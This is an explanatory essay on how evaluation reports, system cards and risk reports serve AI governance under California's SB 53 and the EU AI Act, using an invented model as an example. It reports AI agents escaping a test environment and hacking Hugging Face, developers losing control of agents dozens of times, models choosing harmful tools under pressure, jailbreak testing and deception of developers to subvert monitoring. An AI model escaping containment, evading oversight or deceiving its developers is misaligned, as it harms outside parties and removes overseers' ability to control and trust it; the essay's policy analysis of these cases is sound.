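# Evidence of AI safety: what regulators, customers and the public ask for, and how evaluation reports serve governance

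## What counts as evidence of safety, and what is an evaluation report?

Evidence of AI safety is information that helps people judge how likely an AI model is to cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Most debate about it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The evidence comes largely from evaluations, which are tests that developers, government institutes or independent organisations run on a model. An evaluation report records what the testers examined, how they examined it, what they found and what the results imply.

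*Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 essay from the AI Research Center, traces the idea to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed the model card, a structured statement of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Developers then made voluntary promises. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, dates its first policy on catastrophic risks to September 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 developers that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. The first binding duties took effect in August 2025, under the European Union's AI Act, and in January 2026, under a California law on frontier models.

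### What a benchmark score leaves out

The developer of an invented model, Heron, announces that it answered 60 percent of the questions on a biology benchmark correctly, well ahead of the company's previous model. This result comes from a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophers that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Heron's score is evidence about its capability in biology, but it doesn't show whether Heron would help a stranger grow a dangerous virus, or whether a filter would catch the request.

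A buyer also cannot assume that a more capable model behaves better. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that year's models would take harmful shortcuts and found that this tendency was largely unrelated to general capability.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is also a capability test, but its tasks are steps toward a harm, such as acquiring a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, so the result can serve as safety evidence. If Heron fails such tasks after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably cannot help anyone much in causing the harm, and its developer has a simple argument for releasing it. If Heron passes, the developer loses that argument and has to show that safeguards would stop the harm.

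Companies are losing the ability to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing beforehand could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not proved that the models could do this either.

A model's failure on a test can also be too reassuring. One biology test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens, far short of the level Anthropic had set for even "low concern". But Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and pass designs that would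 not, and plans to drop the test.

### Four kinds of evaluation

The same system card has examples of every main kind of evaluation. Its coding benchmarks are capability evaluations, and on some of them the new model matched or beat its predecessor at roughly half the cost per task. Its two long virology tasks are dangerous-capability evaluations, in which the model tries to design a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, and Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable.

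A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and access limits withstand attempts to defeat them. Anthropic and outside testers attacked the filters that block hacking requests to Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its restrictions). This result doesn't measure how good the model is at hacking. Similarly, a safeguard test of Heron would involve little biology, because the testers would spend their time disguising the questions.

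A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Sehwag and colleagues built 5,874 tasks for this purpose. In each, a model working as an agent can finish its job with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions warn the model against the harmful tool and explain the consequences of using it. The safe tool then keeps returning errors, while deadlines or shrinking resources add pressure. Because the tools are simulated, a model can choose a dangerous action even if it lacks the skill to carry it out, so the evaluation can measure tendency separately from ability.

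Under pressure, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0 percent on a measure of choosing the harmful tool. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the harmful tool was given a harmless-sounding name, although its function and the warnings stayed the same. This increase suggests that the model had been reacting more to alarming words than to consequences. A model that follows the rules in this test cannot finish its task, so the percentages do not predict behaviour in ordinary use.

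Propensities can lower a risk as well as raise it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate would be less likely to succeed at persuasion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests that developers consider propensities, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes, but researchers have had far less practice measuring them than capabilities. A propensity test would matter most for Heron if the company planned to let it run laboratory software on its own.

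### From a score to a judgement about risk

A regulator, or a hospital that wants to buy Heron, needs several more facts before it can use the 60 percent to judge risk. One is which version of Heron the company tested. Developers test snapshots from different stages of training, and one model can go by several names and version labels. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) had to sort this out when they collected published results for *Evaluation Cards*. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable has stricter filters and Mythos goes only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the earlier Fable 5 passed requests that the company considered dual-use, including ones in virology and toxicology, to the weaker Opus 5. A hospital that bought Fable 5 because of a virology score could therefore have received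 answers from Opus 5.

The buyer also needs to know how hard the testers tried to get Heron's best performance, which is called elicitation. A refusal earns no credit, even if the model could have answered correctly. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused. Scores also depend on the testers' technique. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. If Heron's 60 percent came from the public version on a single attempt, its real ability may be much higher.

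A human baseline can show that a middling score is well above what specialists achieve. On the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than twice the 0.221 average of the experts who took it. Expert ratings of the model's help bear more directly on harm than this test does. When biology experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4, the median was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. But these ratings are less consistent than the test, since two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable colleague and a third gave it 0.

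This evidence has no consequence until someone sets a threshold for action. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer decides in advance will require stronger protection, on the principle that safeguards must grow with capability. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting promises if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, add controls on use and monitor the model in real time.

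Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon. Anthropic's protections at that level include filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. A model reaches the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic then plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. Some developers have promised more drastic steps. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, Meta's framework rules out releasing a model at its "high" risk level and calls for stopping development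 at "critical".

Developers set these thresholds themselves and can change them, so "below the threshold" can mean different things at different times. Anthropic revised its higher threshold in May 2026, saying that the new version better tracks the threat it is worried about. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic itself says its models may now give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new wording.

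Anthropic has also loosened the commitment behind its thresholds. Until February 2026, it was committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its current policy includes plans the company expects to carry out regardless, but the more ambitious standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may well be right about the world's total risk, but under a policy like this, a regulator who learned that Heron had crossed a threshold would still have to find out what the company did next.

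So the safeguards need their own evidence. A company that has built filters may not be running them. For example, the 133 million conversations in The Next Web's headline took place with Anthropic's biological filters off. For Heron, a regulator would want a safeguard evaluation of the version on sale and some record that the filters were working.

The remaining risk is the risk left after safeguards, and no test produces a number for it. Anthropic interprets its virology results as supporting the view that Mythos 5.1 may cross the lower threshold. It treats the model as if it does, takes the safeguards into account, and judges the catastrophic risk to be low but "still not negligible". Outsiders can dispute each step of that reasoning, which they couldn't do if they had only Heron's 60 percent.

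### Who writes which document

The facts about Heron would be spread over several documents, which readers often confuse.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it would contain about Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The public, regulators, the developer's own staff | The biology threshold, and the safeguards due if Heron crosses it |
| System card (or model card) | The developer | Users, customers, researchers | Heron's main test results, its safeguards and the decision to release it |
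| Evaluation report | The developer or a third-party evaluator | Anyone who wants to check a particular claim | The version, methods and expert baseline behind the 60 percent |
| Risk report | The developer | Its board and staff; the public, with redactions | The risk that remains from Heron and the company's other models |
| Audit report | An independent auditor | The board, executives and sometimes regulators; the public in shortened form | Whether the company's claims about Heron are true and whether it followed its framework |

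The documents overlap. An evaluation report may be a chapter in a system card, or an outside tester may publish it separately. The term "system card" is also used loosely. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that OpenAI used it in 2025 for its document on GPT-5, a product that sends each question to one of several models, while Anthropic uses it for the document that accompanies a model release.

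System cards and risk reports are easy to confuse because the same company writes both and many results appear in both. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but a risk report only every three to six months. The risk report covers all the models the company has on the market and weighs their capabilities against its safeguards. Staff experts draft it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. Anthropic issued the first risk report under its current policy in February 2026.

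A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When Anthropic practiced making such an argument, it called the result a "risk report" to avoid implying that it had shown the risk to be at some predetermined level.

Outsiders can review a risk report without auditing the company. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material it relied on, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

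Of these words, "audit" has the least settled meaning. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) use it for any formalised evaluation of a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve "frontier AI audit" for an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, with deep access to the developer's non-public information. A university laboratory that reran the biology benchmark on Heron under a formal procedure would be auditing Heron by the first definition but only evaluating it by the second, because it would not have checked the developer's claims and practices, such as whether the filters were on.

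## What must AI developers disclose under state laws in the United States?

The main state law on frontier models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. It largely leaves developers to decide how safe a model has to be. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws.

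### Which companies and which risks

The text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training in stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run of this size. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

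Most of the law's duties apply to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would have only the duties in the middle column.

| Subject | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments |
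| Risk from internal use | No duty to report | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| False or misleading statements | None allowed about catastrophic risk | None allowed about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework |
| Fines under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework and the risk assessments concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out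 a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The definition excludes help that a user could have found in much the same form in public sources, as well as falls in a company's share price. It would also exclude harm from a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice one at a time, however many of them it hurt.

### One model's path through SB 53

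Suppose Heron, the invented model from the previous section, belongs to a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, and its training passes the computing threshold. The company must already have published a framework that covers its frontier models. The statute lists ten matters the framework must describe, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the protections it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The company must describe its approach to each, but it chooses the approach, so it could set Heron's biology threshold high or low.

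The company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it does not. This is probably SB 53's biggest change from the older system of voluntary promises. The company can still change the framework without anyone's permission, for example by redrawing a threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

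Suppose next that the company's engineers use Heron for four months before releasing it. No transparency report is due yet, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. Lending Heron to an outside laboratory for evaluation doesn't count as deployment either. But the company must send the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The agency must restrict access to these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a public-records request.

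The transparency report is due by the day of release. It gives the release date, the languages Heron supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Because the company is large, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved, though the law does not require any such involvement.

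A system card that contains all this satisfies the law, so a developer that already publishes thorough system cards may need to change very little. The hospital considering buying Heron would learn that the company had assessed catastrophic risks and what it had concluded. SB 53 would not entitle the hospital to the details needed to interpret a score, such as which version the company tested or how hard the testers tried to get its best performance.

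The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of Heron's weights or loss of control over Heron, if either results in death or injury, and any harm that results when a catastrophic risk becomes real.

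One category of incident does not require anyone to be injured. It would apply if Heron deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can also tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the company may not retaliate. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

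If the company fails to publish a required report, misleads the public about Heron's risks or ignores its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue for these fines. The law excuses a false statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.05 percent of that revenue.

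No one outside the company ever has to approve Heron. SB 53 sets no standard that a model must meet, requires no independent audit, and gives no agency the power to hold back a release. California regulates driverless cars differently. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways in November 2026, effective immediately, after a series of traffic violations.

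### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to her announcement, developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees large developers. A company that sells the same model in both states will probably have to organise its incident response around the shorter deadline.

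Federal law could also override these state laws, and some in Washington have tried to make that happen. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Arguments about disclosure

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way out of what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule written today may lock in the wrong precautions, but waiting to learn more may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government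 bodies verify their claims.

This is a reasonable plan for a legislature that doesn't yet know which precautions work, but it depends on verification, and SB 53 provides less of that than the slogan suggests. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the statute doesn't let it test a model or demand the data behind a summary.

Singer and colleagues say California will still need to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as open, including how much detail a framework should contain and which companies the law should cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions that determine who is covered.

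It is also too early to tell how much useful evidence the law will produce. The state's first annual reports on incidents and on employees' warnings are due in 2027, and they will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The state can choose whether to pass individual reports to legislators.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is much more critical of SB 53. It rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale and gives it no top ratings. It rates transparency, security and cooperation "partial". It rates safety and accountability only "vague", because the law does not ban deploying dangerous models or require an independent audit, among other gaps. The analysis concludes that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure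 of intentions".

The law requires a little more than that phrase suggests. Heron's developer would have to summarise its results as well as its plans, and the state could fine it for not following those plans. Some of the low ratings also concern matters that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as intellectual property rights in training data. But the main criticism seems right. The company could report that Heron gives substantial help with biological weapons, release it anyway under a permissive framework, and still comply with SB 53.

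Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047. According to the Stanford analysis, it would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board.

The choice between the two bills looked different after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is unsurprising given the law's definitions, since Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The agents' conduct might have come closer to the category for deceiving a developer, but that category requires proof of materially increased catastrophic risk.

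Regulators have learned more from the Hugging Face attack than from almost any other safety failure, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. This is a serious gap in a law meant to produce evidence. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, said that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. In August, OpenAI also said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

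### Enforcement

Because SB 53 makes frameworks binding, outsiders can now accuse a company of breaking the law by breaking its own policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did so in February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous.

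Only the attorney general could take such a complaint to court under SB 53. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules also has a reason to write them vaguely, since vague commitments are hard to break.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relying on older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

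The complaint concerns OpenAI's statements as much as its agents' behaviour. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company instead deliberately left safeguards off those models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. The nuisance claim is based on the danger to everyone else who uses a computer connected to the internet.

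SB 53 provides only fines for breaches of its disclosure rules, while the older laws allow smaller fines but stronger remedies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. If the court does so, a judge will have a say in how a frontier developer tests its models before release.

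The suit also provides evidence of how much companies disclose voluntarily. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 did not require the company to report the others unless they injured someone or met one of the law's other conditions.

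The attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. He says in the complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, a prosecutor who can legally demand documents got little beyond the count of incidents. The Office of Emergency Services, which has to rely on companies' own summaries, is unlikely to learn more.

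OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case is at an early stage, and the state has yet to prove its allegations.

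In November 2026, four non-profit groups brought a separate, broader case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. For example, it cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Candid statements about risk can therefore become evidence against the companies that make them, so their lawyers may advise them to say no more than the law requires.

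## What must developers show regulators in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and give that evidence to a regulator on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines. California's Office of Emergency Services has none of these powers under SB 53.

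### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* covers every general-purpose model on the EU market. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes the training and testing process and evaluation results. They must also tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk".

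Heron's score of 60 percent on the biology benchmark would go into this file. The duty to find out whether Heron could help someone make a weapon comes from Article 55, not Article 53, and Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, because so many people use them or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's law, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths, so large-scale manipulation of voters could qualify. In practice, the EU identifies these models by the computing power used to train them, and its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) estimated that about 33 models exceeded it, although the experts who drafted the EU's guidance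 had expected to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

Article 55 adds four duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
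- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run or what results would be good enough. Its duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

### How the Code of Practice turns duties into steps

The Code of Practice, which the AI Office published in July 2025, fills in much of the missing detail. According to Soder and Prović, it was meant to avoid both very specific rules, which go out of date, and vague ones, which leave companies unsure how to comply. European standards bodies normally supply such detail, but they can take years. Instead, 13 scientists led an eleven-month drafting process with more than 1,000 participants. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for general-purpose models in general, and the third,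 on safety and security, is for those with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that the AI Office may expect such companies to meet comparable standards. Signing doesn't protect a company from fines, though the AI Office will take the company's commitments into account when setting the amount.

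OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the early signatories, and by August 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had also signed. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

A signatory to the Code first writes a Safety and Security Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework must divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the company's models have not yet reached.

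In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the tier for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this definition, so another developer could choose forty hours. But every developer must assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

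The company then runs light tests during training and a full risk assessment before release. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, a condition that SB 53 does not include. If Heron posed a serious biological risk, its developer would have to argue in the EU that the risk was acceptable.

### What goes into a Model Report

The developer makes that argument in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office for each model. The report describes the model, including its design and how it is meant to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends including the system prompts, or standing instructions, that the company gives the model in each of its products. These can matter a great deal because the same model may behave differently in a chat service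 and in a coding tool.

The company must also explain why it judges the risk acceptable. It compares the model with its risk tiers and leaves a safety margin for abilities that testers failed to bring out, abilities that appear later, and safeguards that users might get around. If Heron scored 60 percent on a virology test and the next tier began at 70, the company would have to explain why a ten-point margin was enough.

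The evidence for this judgement comes from the company's evaluations. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, which can include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. They must also develop scenarios of how harm might occur and estimate its likelihood and severity, in numbers or in words. Under METR's example framework, a developer should also use strong elicitation and make its results reproducible. A careful report on Heron would therefore show the AI Office how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's capabilities, which SB 53 does not require.

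The Model Report includes any available reports from external evaluators or security auditors. Soder and Prović note that the Code requires external evaluations only in specific circumstances, and an outside evaluator may still depend on the developer for access or money. After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of the model, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow responsible disclosure rules.

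The report then describes the mitigations, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring its use and releasing it in stages. It also covers security against theft. For Heron, it would describe the biology filters and the company's reasons for thinking they work.

A developer has to update its Model Report when the relevant facts change. According to Latham & Watkins, a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model is a reason for an update. A new jailbreak that defeated Heron's filters could be another, since it would undermine the argument for release. In METR's example, the developer also repeats the full assessment of its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or the developer is about to release a stronger model.

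Latham & Watkins say the AI Office must receive the report before the model goes on the market, while Soder and Prović say it is due at release or shortly afterwards. Either way, the AI Office does not have to approve the report, so Heron could be on sale before any official has read the company's argument. The public will see at most a summary of the report.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

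| Legal basis | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and other information | Requests since August, including to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | None announced |
| Article 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | None announced |

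Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and eventually fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Commission's power to evaluate models could give it much deeper access. Detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators did. This is useful because a developer that saw the test questions could prepare its next model for them. When the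 Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalls in September when asked about OpenAI's agents. The fines are also much larger than California's. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $60 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

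So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

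In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says these cover how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

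These investigations may show whether the Act covers testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption leaves the Commission without authority over test incidents. But Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from a model's development. In guidelines quoted by METR, the Commission also says that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and that risk assessment must continue throughout.

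The Commission's reading is convincing for a model that the company later sells in the EU, but weaker for a prototype that the company never releases, because the prototype may never become a "general-purpose model" in the legal sense. SB 53 is clearer on this point, because its reporting duties explicitly cover internal use.

### High-risk systems and the postponed deadlines

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Some are tools for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Others are part of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Before selling one, the maker has to document that it meets legal requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment. Many makers can do this assessment themselves, but some need an independent body. If a company used Heron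 to build a tool for sorting job applications, the company would need to show that the tool conforms, but Heron's developer would not need to do so for the underlying model.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed key requirements, as the lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna explain. Those for high-risk systems with sensitive uses now apply from December 2, 2027. From that date, some organisations that use these systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* gives August 2, 2028 as the deadline for AI in regulated products. For now, Heron's developer must therefore show the EU more safety evidence than the maker of the hiring tool.

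### Who decides what counts as adequate evidence?

Companies that follow the Code must justify their decisions, but they still choose their risk tiers, most of their tests and the rules for scoring them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind* that the AI Office therefore enforces standards that developers partly define themselves. Lena is especially concerned about decisions that look technical but depend on a judgement about what "safe" means or which kind of mistake is worse.

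One of her examples is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, treating the model as capable but unwilling.

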